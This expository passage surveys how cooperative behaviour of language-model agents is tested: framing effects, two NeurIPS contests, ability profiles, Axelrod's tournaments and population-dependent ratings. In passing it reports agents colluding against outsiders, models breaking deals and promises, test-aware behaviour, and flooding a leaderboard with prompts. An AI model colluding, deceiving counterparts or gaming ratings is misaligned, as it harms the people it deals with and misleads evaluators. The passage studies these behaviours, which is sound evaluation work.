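Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, did the best-known early experiment on framing, which means changing the story around a game without changing the game. They set four two-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in five contexts, such as a meeting of two chief executives, a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. GPT-4 always cooperated between friends in all four games. In the other contexts, it mostly cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two. It justified its behaviour towards friends by the value of a long relationship, although the instructions ruled that out. GPT-3.5 responded more to the context than to the game, and often defected even in a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever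 the other player does.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) measures strategic robustness, which it defines as making the same choices, equally often, after any rewording that preserves the payoffs. It estimates that cooperation is about 31 percentage points higher when the game is presented as a story about friends than as a story about business. The paper reconstructed that figure from published rates for three models and ran no new games, so the estimate doesn't show whether current models behave better.

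Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested newer models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They described the game plainly, in moral terms or in terms of risk. The largest difference in cooperation between wordings was 19.3 points for pairs of GPT-5.2 agents and 3.3 points for pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares the same three wordings.) Rewriting the agents' persona had a much larger effect. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of a strategic persona, but only 23.0% with a descriptive version meant to be equivalent. A fuller description may suggest more about how the character would act, so this comparison isn't quite as clean as rewording the rules. Still, a developer who edits an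 agent's prompt for style could make the same sort of change without noticing.

A change in wording can affect cooperation even when the numbers are logically equivalent. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cooperation fell when the prompt replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and converted the score to match, so that 80% similar became 20% different.

In *LudoBench*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models identical positions from the board game Ludo, once with a neutral history and once with a story in which an opponent had recently captured the model's piece. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of the pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, while the other four models changed theirs in 6% or fewer. Jain and Kumar attribute the changes to the narrative alone. But some of the stories say that the opponent passed up a safer move to make the capture, which is evidence about how it will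 play next that a careful player could reasonably use.

Rewording can also make a problem harder to solve, and in a test with counterparts, the model's confusion could look like a change in attitude. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games that run as programs, each at five levels of difficulty. A model asks questions about something hidden and then submits an answer, so there is no counterpart. One set of variants gives the same puzzle a new story, so the points of a network might become patients who have met each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate dropped by 3 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the difficulty, and Claude 4.5's by 1 to 4, while Qwen3-max did slightly better at the two hardest levels. Irrelevant text in the rules and replies lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 49.2% to 42.8%. When the program gave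 one wrong reply and corrected it on the next turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%. A false reply can therefore lower success more than a new story does, even if the program corrects it on the next turn. Testers could usefully try the same thing with a counterpart's messages.

Many studies can't detect any of this because they use a single wording. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models against 240 classic strategies in games that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending. They first piloted several prompts and kept the most consistent one. This makes the results steadier but leaves out wordings under which the models might have played differently.

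### Crossing opponents with rules

Suppose a tester has 20 opponents, 5 payoff tables, 4 lengths and 6 wordings. A crossed design tests every combination of these, for a total of 20 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 2,400. A smaller design starts from one baseline and changes one factor at a time, which takes only 1 + 19 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 32 combinations but can miss a failure completely.

A hypothetical focal agent plays tit for tat when the prompt states the number of rounds, but always cooperates when the prompt gives a chance of ending. The second behavior is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in at least 98.7% of its choices in the sessions that Zheng and colleagues ran with a stated chance of continuing. The baseline is tit for tat over ten rounds. The table gives the agent's points per round.

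| Opponent | Ten rounds | 10% chance of ending each round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 0.9 | 0 |

Changing only the length does no harm. Changing only the opponent gives 0.9, close to the 1 point that the best possible play would earn against it. With both changes the agent earns nothing, because it goes on cooperating with an opponent that never does. None of the 32 combinations includes both changes. Statisticians call the missing part an interaction:

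> V(q₂, r₂) − V(q₂, r₁) − V(q₁, r₂) + V(q₁, r₁) = 0 − 0.9 − 3 + 3 = −0.9

Here q₁ and r₁ are the baseline opponent and length, and q₂ and r₂ are the new ones. If the two effects simply added up, the result would be zero, and the tester could safely predict the bottom right cell from the other three.

Of the 2,400 combinations, 5 × 6 = 30 contain this opponent with this length. A tester who can't run them all can choose 120 that include every pair of settings at least once. No smaller set can do this, since the opponents and wordings alone make 20 × 6 = 120 pairs. If the failure also depends on one particular wording, only 5 of the 2,400 combinations contain it, and covering every set of three settings takes at least 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations. If the agent behaves somewhat randomly, the tester also has to run each combination several times. The tester has to look at the results for each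 combination separately, because 30 failures barely change an average over 2,400.

Interactions like this occur in real tests. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting GPT-5.2's persona shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed opponents and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Presumably each agent was also responding to the other's changed play. For DeepSeek V3.2, the shift was smaller between two agents than against the fixed opponents, so even the direction of the interaction depends on the model.

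### The generator's range and the training data

All 2,400 combinations are still prisoner's dilemmas or close relatives of them, and one team wrote all the wordings. If the tester uses half of the combinations to fix problems in the agent and the other half to check it, a good result is evidence about how the agent behaves within that set. It is much weaker evidence about a seventh wording by somebody else, or a game with a third move. Holding back a whole payoff table or wording is a harder test, but the same people usually wrote that one too.

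Automatic generation makes the grid larger, but the grid is still limited. The 474 games came from more than 2,000 candidates that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 wrote to a plan combining four kinds of data structure with three kinds of inference. Fan and colleagues then dropped the games that these models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, along with others that looked faulty or ambiguous. This makes sense for ranking models, since a game they all fail can't separate them, but it discards some of the most interesting cases for someone looking for failures.

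Familiar games raise another difficulty, because a model may have seen the answer in training. Payne and Alloui-Cros, Ye and colleagues and Singh and colleagues all used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are standard in the literature. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the chance of ending makes memorised play of little use. It does make a winning sequence of moves hard to recall, but textbooks also state the general rule that cooperation needs a long future, so Gemini's switch at 75% could come from calculation or from remembering that rule. In the older experiments by Lorè and Heydari, GPT-4 often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that it recognised the type of game and gave less attention to the details. A model that relies on recognition may play well in the textbook game but miss the same structure elsewhere, for example in a dispute over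 a late delivery.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out recall by inventing 20 games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same, and agents can learn more slowly there, especially weaker models. But these are one-player games, and every version comes from one of the 20 templates. Testing conduct towards counterparts in the same way would require new games whose other players also have aims the model hasn't read about.

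## What contests with hidden partners found

Agents have less chance to rely on familiar answers when their developers can't practise on the test. In two contests at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the finished agents with hidden partners. The results show how well scores carry over to new partners, at least when the same people design both the practice and the test.

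### The Concordia Contest

The 2024 contest used Concordia, a program for text games in which a language model acts as game master. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and the game master decides what happens. Smith and colleagues report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and teams supplied only the scaffolding, the code around the model that stores memories and builds prompts. Any difference between two teams' scores therefore reflects their scaffolding, and the overall level of the scores is weak evidence about today's models.

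The contest had five environments. The organisers labelled each one in advance with the skills they expected it to demand.

| Environment | Situation | Skills listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
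| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

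For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on the public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios, which used the same five environments but changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. So the contest tested agents with new partners in familiar kinds of game, and an entirely new kind could have been harder.

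Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest result theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The mean was 0.426, though in one scenario the average came close to 0.9. The theoretical maximum may be out of reach with a stubborn partner, so a mean of 0.426 doesn't imply that agents took 43% of their chances to cooperate. Dividing each score by what a best response would earn, as ZSC-Eval does, would help to show whether a low score came from a weak agent or from a partner no agent could do well with. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' own reference agent, which they called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well as it or worse.

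Agents did badly where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour (recognising uncooperative moves and punishing them appropriately). Each of these labels was associated with an average score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The organisers chose the labels before they saw any results, so they couldn't have fitted them to the scores. But only Pub Coordination has the coordination label, and only Reality Show has the convention following label. Low scores in Pub Coordination may therefore reflect poor coordination or some other difficulty in that game.

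### Why agents scored higher in practice

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting, tuning an agent to particular scenarios in ways that don't help elsewhere. If so, the low mean score doesn't show the limit of what language models could do in these games, or even of what Gemma 2 could do with different scaffolding.

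Other things could have widened the gap. The public scenarios used cooperative partners, but some hidden ones included uncooperative partners to test whether agents would adapt. The organisers also changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted some teams' comparisons. Daily submissions probably also inflated the practice scores. If an agent's true average is 0.45 and its daily score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 30 scores will be about 0.55. A team that compares its final score with its best daily score will see a drop even if the hidden scenarios are no harder.

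The rational agent could help distinguish these causes, because no team had tuned it on the public scenarios. If its score fell as much as the entrants' scores, the hidden scenarios were probably just harder. If its score held steady, overfitting or lucky practice scores would be more likely.

Even without knowing the cause, a developer shouldn't use a practice score to estimate how an agent will do with strangers. An average over a sample of opponents is a fair estimate of the average over D only if nobody used that sample to shape the agent. A company that revises an agent every week until it does well against the in-house opponents has the same problem. To get a fair estimate, it needs opponents that played no part in those revisions.

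Good results with the organisers' hidden partners also didn't guarantee good results with other entrants' agents. After the 14 scenarios, the organisers had the five leading entries and the rational agent play with one another. MegaMind, which had ranked first by Elo (a rating based on wins and losses), came last of the six. It chose among several "expert" personalities to counter each agent it met. The winner of this round had ranked fourth on the hidden scenarios, and its developers had designed it to look for common ground while still taking its own expected profit into account.

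### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe a similar contest from 2023 in *Melting Pot Contest*. It used four Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, and teams could train their agents or write rules for them by hand. There were 22 public scenarios and 51 held-out ones. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored higher than the organisers' best baseline. However, for ten days before the final, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and adjust their agents. They had received no feedback on the other 39.

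The winning team wrote all its rules by hand. In a game called Territory, players claim walls with a beam and can eliminate one another. The winner's agents began each episode with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam. They took any neighbour that didn't perform the routine to be a background player and treated it as an enemy. Another leading team's agents recognised one another by the walls they coloured first. In one episode that Trivedi and colleagues describe, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared its territory.

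A milder version of this happened in Clean Up, where some background players would clean the river once somebody else had started. Focal agents lined up so they could recognise their teammates, got the background players to clean, and spent the rest of their time eating apples.

Hiding the partners did not stop the Territory trick, because an agent can notice that a stranger hasn't given the team's signal without knowing anything else about the stranger. The contest was meant to reward behavior that carries over well to new partners, and the trick probably would, but those partners do badly when it is used. Both contests set out to measure cooperative intelligence, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) defines as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The Melting Pot ranking measured only whether agents achieved their goals,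 since it left out the background players' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left those players with poor returns, especially when the teams had written their agents' rules by hand.

Concordia's designers tried to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well only if others gained too. At least two teams still built agents to detect copies of themselves or likely colluders. Both entries ranked below the rational agent on the hidden scenarios, so the detection gave them no obvious advantage.

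The Melting Pot ranking also averaged over the four games. The top two teams did very well in a few and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams on each game would have prevented this. They also concluded that their hidden scenarios were probably more like the public ones than they had intended.

### Ability profiles

Unlike an overall average, an ability profile is meant to help researchers see which situations an agent handles badly and predict how it will do when those situations become more common. Researchers label each scenario with the skills it demands and use the agent's scores to infer how much of each skill it has. They can then predict its score in any other scenario with the same kinds of labels.

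Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, did this for the Melting Pot entries. They started from 16 labels for the 51 hidden scenarios. After removing duplicates and any label that didn't go with lower scores, they had seven, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. They fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats abilities as unobserved quantities that help to produce the scores. Each entry gets a value θ_j between 0 and 1 for each ability j, and a base chance ρ for the abilities that a scenario doesn't demand. The predicted score is

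> f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇, where f_j = θ_j if the scenario demands ability j, and f_j = ρ otherwise.

One of the winning team's entries had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity value of 0.416. For a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of 0.837⁷, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the prediction is 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or about 0.14. Because the model multiplies the factors, a very low value for one demanded ability makes the whole prediction low, however good the entry is at everything else.

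The winning team's three entries had reciprocity values between 0.40 and 0.43, while one entry from a lower-ranked team reached 0.83. Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance. Tešić and colleagues suggest that these entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that demanded little cooperation. This fits the winner's behaviour in Territory, but the base chance also partly reflects how well an entry does overall, because it appears in most of the seven factors for most scenarios.

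The ability labels "time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues kept only "time pressure". An entry with a low value for time pressure may therefore be bad at choosing partners instead, and no analysis of these results could tell which.

Researchers have tested the profiles' predictions in both contests, each time comparing them with a simple baseline, which predicts that an agent will get its average score from the training data, and with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that gives no ability profile.

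| Analysis | Cases to predict | Profiles against the agent's average | Profiles against XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues, Melting Pot | Other scenarios from the same four games | Better for 7 of 8 entries, equal for 1 | Worse for all 8 |
| Tešić and colleagues, Melting Pot | Mostly more episodes of the same scenarios | Better for most entries | Slightly worse |
| Smith and colleagues, Concordia | Not specified | Better overall, worse for some agents | Worse |

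Tešić and colleagues divided the 80 episodes that most entries played in each scenario into 16 blocks of five, which gave 816 results per entry. They used 653 for training and 163 for testing. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they can't have kept every scenario's results together, and a random split would put results from almost every scenario in both sets. The test therefore mainly shows that the profiles can predict what happens when an agent meets the same partners again.

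The earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues is more informative about strangers. They used one average result per scenario, trained on 90% of the scenarios and tested on the rest, and repeated this three times. Averaged over the eight entries, the mean squared error was 0.055 for the simple baseline, 0.026 for the profiles and 0.013 for XGBoost. (These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results and differ slightly from its printed averages.) The typical errors were therefore about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. XGBoost had the advantage of learning from all eight entries together, whereas each profile used the results of one entry.

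This is some evidence that skill labels help to predict results with new groups of partners. But this version of the model also had a label for each of the four games, so part of its success may come from a team's strength at a particular game, such as Territory. Nobody used the profiles to predict scores in a fifth game. A fairly easy check would be to fit the model on three games and predict the fourth, without game labels. Tešić and colleagues say it is an open question whether their model works in other test suites.

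### Testing properties instead of whole games

In 2025, researchers in the Cooperative AI community proposed measuring an agent's properties directly, using tasks designed for each one. Testers would first find out how a property such as keeping commitments affects interactions between agents, and then measure how much of it a particular agent has.

Simple games like the prisoner's dilemma are easy to score but differ greatly from real dealings. In more complicated games, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it was uncooperative or because it reasoned badly. Models may also know the classic games from their training data, respond to the wording instead of the payoffs, or behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested.

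The proposal also warns that cooperation can come from incompetence. A model that hasn't worked out that cheating would benefit it can look just like a trustworthy one, and a more capable successor might cheat. Incompetence can also make an agent look worse than it is. Participants in the Concordia Contest often saw agents say one thing and then do another, and they attributed this to the limits of the language model. A broken promise in those games therefore wasn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. Incompetence is probably a weaker explanation now that models have improved, and it hardly explains why GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price deal on Vending-Bench and then broke it.

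A workshop of academic and industry researchers produced an initial list of 27 properties in five groups:

- motives, such as altruism or a wish to end up better off than others
- understanding of itself and others, including the ability to judge who is trustworthy
- communication and commitments, including whether it keeps its word at a cost to itself
- social norms, including whether it follows them and helps to enforce them
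- strategy, including how easily others can exploit it.

Some of the listed properties may be undesirable. For example, an agent that is good at making credible threats may be more dangerous. For many of the properties, testers also need to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely choose to.

To test whether an agent keeps its commitments, a tester could have it promise a delivery to one customer and then receive a better offer from another. The tester could vary the size of the offer, the wording and the chance of getting caught, across many everyday tasks that don't look like famous games. Testing exploitability would need other tasks, such as dealing with a counterpart that keeps asking for one more small concession. Studying one property at a time makes it easier to rule out other explanations, and according to the proposal, at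 least some of these tasks would be harder to recognise as tests.

However, a property may not carry over from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept its word in Weakest Link but often broke it in the Volunteer's Dilemma, so a tester who had used only one of these games would have badly misjudged its conduct in the other. According to the proposal, researchers will probably have to split some properties into narrower ones, and an agent may show a property in one group of agents but not in another.

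Even perfect measurements of the focal agent would cover only one side of an encounter. How much an agent's exploitability matters depends on whether its counterpart tries to exploit it, so predicting an encounter with a stranger still requires assumptions about the stranger. If each of the 27 properties could only be present or absent, there would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million, kinds of agent. That is far fewer than the number of possible policies, but still so many that researchers would have to assume most properties act more or less independently. Altruism and exploitability probably don't, since a generous agent may be easier to take advantage of.

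According to the proposal itself, earlier conclusions might no longer hold if researchers have left an important property off the list or defined it badly. The Melting Pot profiles already have this problem, since none of the seven abilities covers recognising one's own teammates, which the winner's strategy in Territory depended on. The profiles also predicted scores poorly for several entries. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the labels may have been uninformative or that something they didn't measure was affecting performance.

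This is why the proposal still includes simulations of whole games. Researchers would measure the properties first, predict how agents with those properties will get on, and then run the game to check. For instance, they might find that two models are equally good at resisting exploitation and at keeping promises that put them at a disadvantage, and predict that groups of either model will manage a shared lake well. If one group then empties the lake, the researchers have either measured a property badly or missed a relevant one.

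## How scores and rankings depend on who is in the population

Changing how often each opponent appears can reverse a ranking, even if every agent plays as before. The table shows this with the three simple policies from the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It gives the scores against always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, in that order, and the average points per match in two populations.

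| Focal policy | Equal shares of all three | Half tit for tat, a quarter each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (50 + 10 + 14)/3 = 24.67 | 50/4 + 10/4 + 14/2 = 22.00 |
| Tit for tat | (30 + 9 + 30)/3 = 23.00 | 30/4 + 9/4 + 30/2 = 24.75 |
| Always cooperate | (30 + 0 + 30)/3 = 20.00 | 30/4 + 0/4 + 30/2 = 22.50 |

When the three strategies have equal shares of the population, always defect averages 2.47 points a round and tit for tat averages 2.30. When half the population plays tit for tat, tit for tat averages 2.48 and always defect averages 2.20, the lowest of the three.

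If a, d and t are the shares of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, then tit for tat's lead over always defect in points per match is

> 16t − 20a − d.

Defectors earn so much from unconditional cooperators that tit for tat needs more than one copy of itself in the population for each unconditional cooperator to outscore defectors. If the other two policies are equally common, tit for tat scores highest once it makes up more than about 40% of the population. A developer choosing between these policies therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many unconditional cooperators the agent will meet.

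### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous by winning both of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which every entry played every other and the highest average score won. The first had 14 entries and a random player, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Rapoport, Seale and Colman re-examined the published scores from that tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). The top eight entries were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, so they scored about 600 against one another, the total for constant cooperation. Their order depended largely on their scores against two lower-ranked entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers.

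An entry called Downing was one of the entries that largely determined how the top contenders ranked. Tit for tat scored 597 against it, while Nydegger, which finished third, scored 158. If we delete Downing from the published table and recalculate the averages, Nydegger wins with an average of 509 points to tit for tat's 498.

The format also affected which strategy won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 players into three groups of five and had the group winners play a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up won 30%.

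The code for the 63 strategies in the second tournament survives, but the final code that ran the tournament doesn't. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the strategies running on modern computers. They replayed the tournament 25,000 times because some strategies randomise and Axelrod's result came from a single run. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner with the same entrants.

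Those entrants also suited tit for tat. Most of them knew that it had won the first time, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it. On average, the strategies cooperated 75% of the time.

To see how much the result depended on this field, Knight and colleagues took 209 other strategies from a software library and added them one at a time. Tit for tat won 177 of the 209 enlarged tournaments (85%). In the other 32, adding the newcomer moved a different original entry, usually Borufsen's, into first place. With two, three and four newcomers, tit for tat won 72%, 61% and 75% of the tournaments.

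The 63% and 85% figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not a rise, as Knight and colleagues treat it. The 63% is the share of reruns that tit for tat won when the field was fixed and only luck varied. The 85% appears to be the share of newcomers that left tit for tat in first place after luck was averaged out. The more useful result for a tester is that about one newcomer in seven was enough to change the winner.

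Noise changed the order more. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping, cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. This is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise. In a tournament without noise that combined all 272 strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place. Automatically trained strategies took most of the places above it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a separate tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit for tat didn't win once in 50,000 reruns.

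The trained strategies may also have had an advantage because they had probably practised against much of the field. Their developers trained them on a set of 170 strategies, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024). To avoid relying on any one field, Glynatsi and colleagues drew about 11,400 random fields of between 3 and 195 strategies and ran each under four sets of rules. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and earlier tournament winners were no longer among the top performers. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the rest of the field, so how often a strategy should cooperate depends on the population. Random fields are a clear improvement on a single field, but they can only contain strategies already in the library.

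### The duplicate problem

A tester who starts with one copy of each of the three simple policies and adds a second tit for tat gets the population that is half tit for tat and a quarter each of the others, so one duplicate was enough to reverse the ranking.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which duplicating an agent breaks a tie. Agent A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and C beats A 99% of the time, so they tie, each winning half its matches. If a copy of C is added, A and B play exactly as before, but their average win rates against the other agents change. B's rises to 66% because it now has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A's falls to 34% because it now has two it nearly always loses to.

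Duplicates can get into a test by accident, since agents from repeated self-play training, or personas that run on one language model, may be nearly the same. People can also add them on purpose. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone could submit prompts to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, any number of times. Someone could therefore raise a model's rating by submitting many versions of a prompt it handles well.

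Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted chance that i wins is

> 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

After each match, Elo raises the winner's rating by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, and lowers the loser's. In the example of A, B and C, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for matches that one side wins 99% of the time.

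Duplicate agents distort Elo ratings even when no agents beat each other in a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings give A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B in the population, that prediction drops to 63%, although A still wins 90% of its matches against C.

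### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies from affecting the scores. It has four steps:

1. Turn each win probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A 99% chance becomes about 4.6, an even chance becomes 0 and a 1% chance becomes −4.6. Put these numbers in a table M.
2. Imagine a game between two people who each choose one of the agents, possibly at random. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other's, so this new game is zero-sum.
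3. Find a way of choosing that nobody can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent a weight. If there are several, use the one with the most even weights (the maximum-entropy one).
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the weighted agents, which is M times the list of weights.

With A, B and C, the weights are one third each and every score is 0. When a copy of C joins, C and the copy get one sixth each, while A and B keep one third each. A's score is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other scores also stay at 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of an agent never changes the scores. If one agent has better than even odds against each of the others, it gets all the weight, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it.

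However, small changes in the results can cause large changes in the scores. In another of their three-agent examples, a tiny change in the log-odds moves one agent's score from 0 to −1.5, roughly from an even chance of winning to an 18% chance. A tester would therefore have to check whether noise in the estimated win rates could explain a gap between two agents' scores.

Nash averaging can also give no weight to most of the data. It works for agents and tasks as well as for agents and opponents, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing tasks that are hard for them. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents playing 54 Atari games, and only four games got any weight. After they added a human and a random player, four games again got weight, but only one was the same as before. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) later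 compared ways of ranking agents from limited data. Elo was consistently reliable despite its known flaws, and Nash averaging did poorly. But the comparison measured success by closeness to a reference ranking, which for Atari was the ranking that agreed best with all the games together, and a method that concentrates on a few difficult games will do badly by that standard.

### Games that are not zero-sum

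Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games, which excludes haggling and the prisoner's dilemma. More general games can have many equilibria that give different scores, and adding a copy to the population may change which one a program picks. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

Marris and colleagues avoid having to select one. Their deviation ratings use a weaker idea, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who assigns a policy to each player at random, with odds that everyone knows. Before seeing the assignment, a player can instead commit to one fixed policy. If no commitment would raise any player's expected payoff, the mediator's odds form a coarse correlated equilibrium. A policy's deviation gain is

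> (expected payoff from committing to the policy) − (expected payoff from following the mediator).

The method chooses the mediator's odds so that the largest gain is as low as possible. It then fixes that gain, makes the next largest as low as possible, and continues until every policy has a fixed gain, which is its rating. The highest possible rating is 0, and adding exact copies of a policy doesn't change the ratings, regardless of the number of players or the payoffs.

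In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the three simple policies, the mediator has both players play tit for tat about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one player always cooperates and the other always defects, with each player equally likely to be the defector. Someone who follows the mediator averages 26.98 points. Committing to tit for tat or to always defect gives 23.66, and committing to always cooperate gives 20.94. The ratings are therefore −3.32 for both tit for tat and always defect, and −6.04 for always cooperate. Adding copies of tit for tat doesn't break the tie. But no real market has a mediator who arranges for people to take turns being exploited, so a developer can't tell from the tie which policy will earn more there.

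Marris and colleagues tried something similar in a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for choosing the same move. Rock had the highest plain average in an evenly drawn population, but scissors did when most players leaned towards paper. The deviation ratings were equal in both cases.

### Missing opponents and meaningful duplicates

These methods can discount extra copies of an opponent, but they can't account for a missing one. If the tester of A, B and C had not known about C, Nash averaging would put all its weight on A and give B a score of −4.6. With C included, all three tie. Deviation ratings have the same limit. When Marris and colleagues drew a population in which nobody played scissors often, the cycle and the tie both disappeared. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say their method is only as good as its data. Measures of opponent diversity can help testers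 notice near-copies, but they too work only on the opponents that somebody has collected.

Removing the effect of duplicates can also discard useful information about how common each kind of agent is. Suppose nine in ten shopping agents run on the same popular model. They may be near-duplicates, but a new agent will meet that model nine times out of ten, so an average-case claim about the new agent's deals should give the model that much weight. Lanctot and colleagues object to Nash averaging partly because it doesn't let evaluators give some tasks more weight. They suggest treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some voting rules guarantee that copying an agent won't change the ranking, and still let evaluators decide how much each task counts. But *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that this isn't enough for an open leaderboard, which outsiders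 can flood with similar prompts.

Which side of the disagreement is right depends mostly on who controls the population. A company that has measured which counterparts its customers deal with should keep those frequencies. A leaderboard that accepts entries or prompts from anyone can't assume its frequencies match the market's, so protection against copies matters more there. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, from Google, shows a leaderboard that ranks language models at the party game Werewolf by an "equilibrium rating". A good rank under any such rating is not an expected score against the opponents a model will meet in use.

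### What to report

The winner of Axelrod's first tournament depends on how a reader summarises the scores, which Rapoport and colleagues reprint. The table shows the results of three entries, each of which played 200-round matches against all 15 players, including a copy of itself.

| Entry | Mean | Third-lowest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 280 | 225 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 354 | 158 |
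| Shubik | 481 | 272 | 265 |

Tit for tat had the highest mean of all 15, Nydegger had the highest third-lowest score, and Shubik had the highest minimum. If strategies had been ranked by matches won, tit for tat would have come last, because it can never outscore its opponent.

The mean score supports a claim about average performance in a population where all 15 players are equally common. If the opponents are only a sample, the claim also needs confidence bounds.

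A low percentile is useful when a developer cares about how often things go badly. Nydegger scored at least 354 against 13 of the 15 players, so in this population it falls below 354 in about 13% of matches. That figure is also an average-case claim, and it would rise if the two difficult opponents became more common. It doesn't limit how low the score can go in those matches. Nydegger has the best result on this measure even though its 158 against Downing is far below tit for tat's lowest score.

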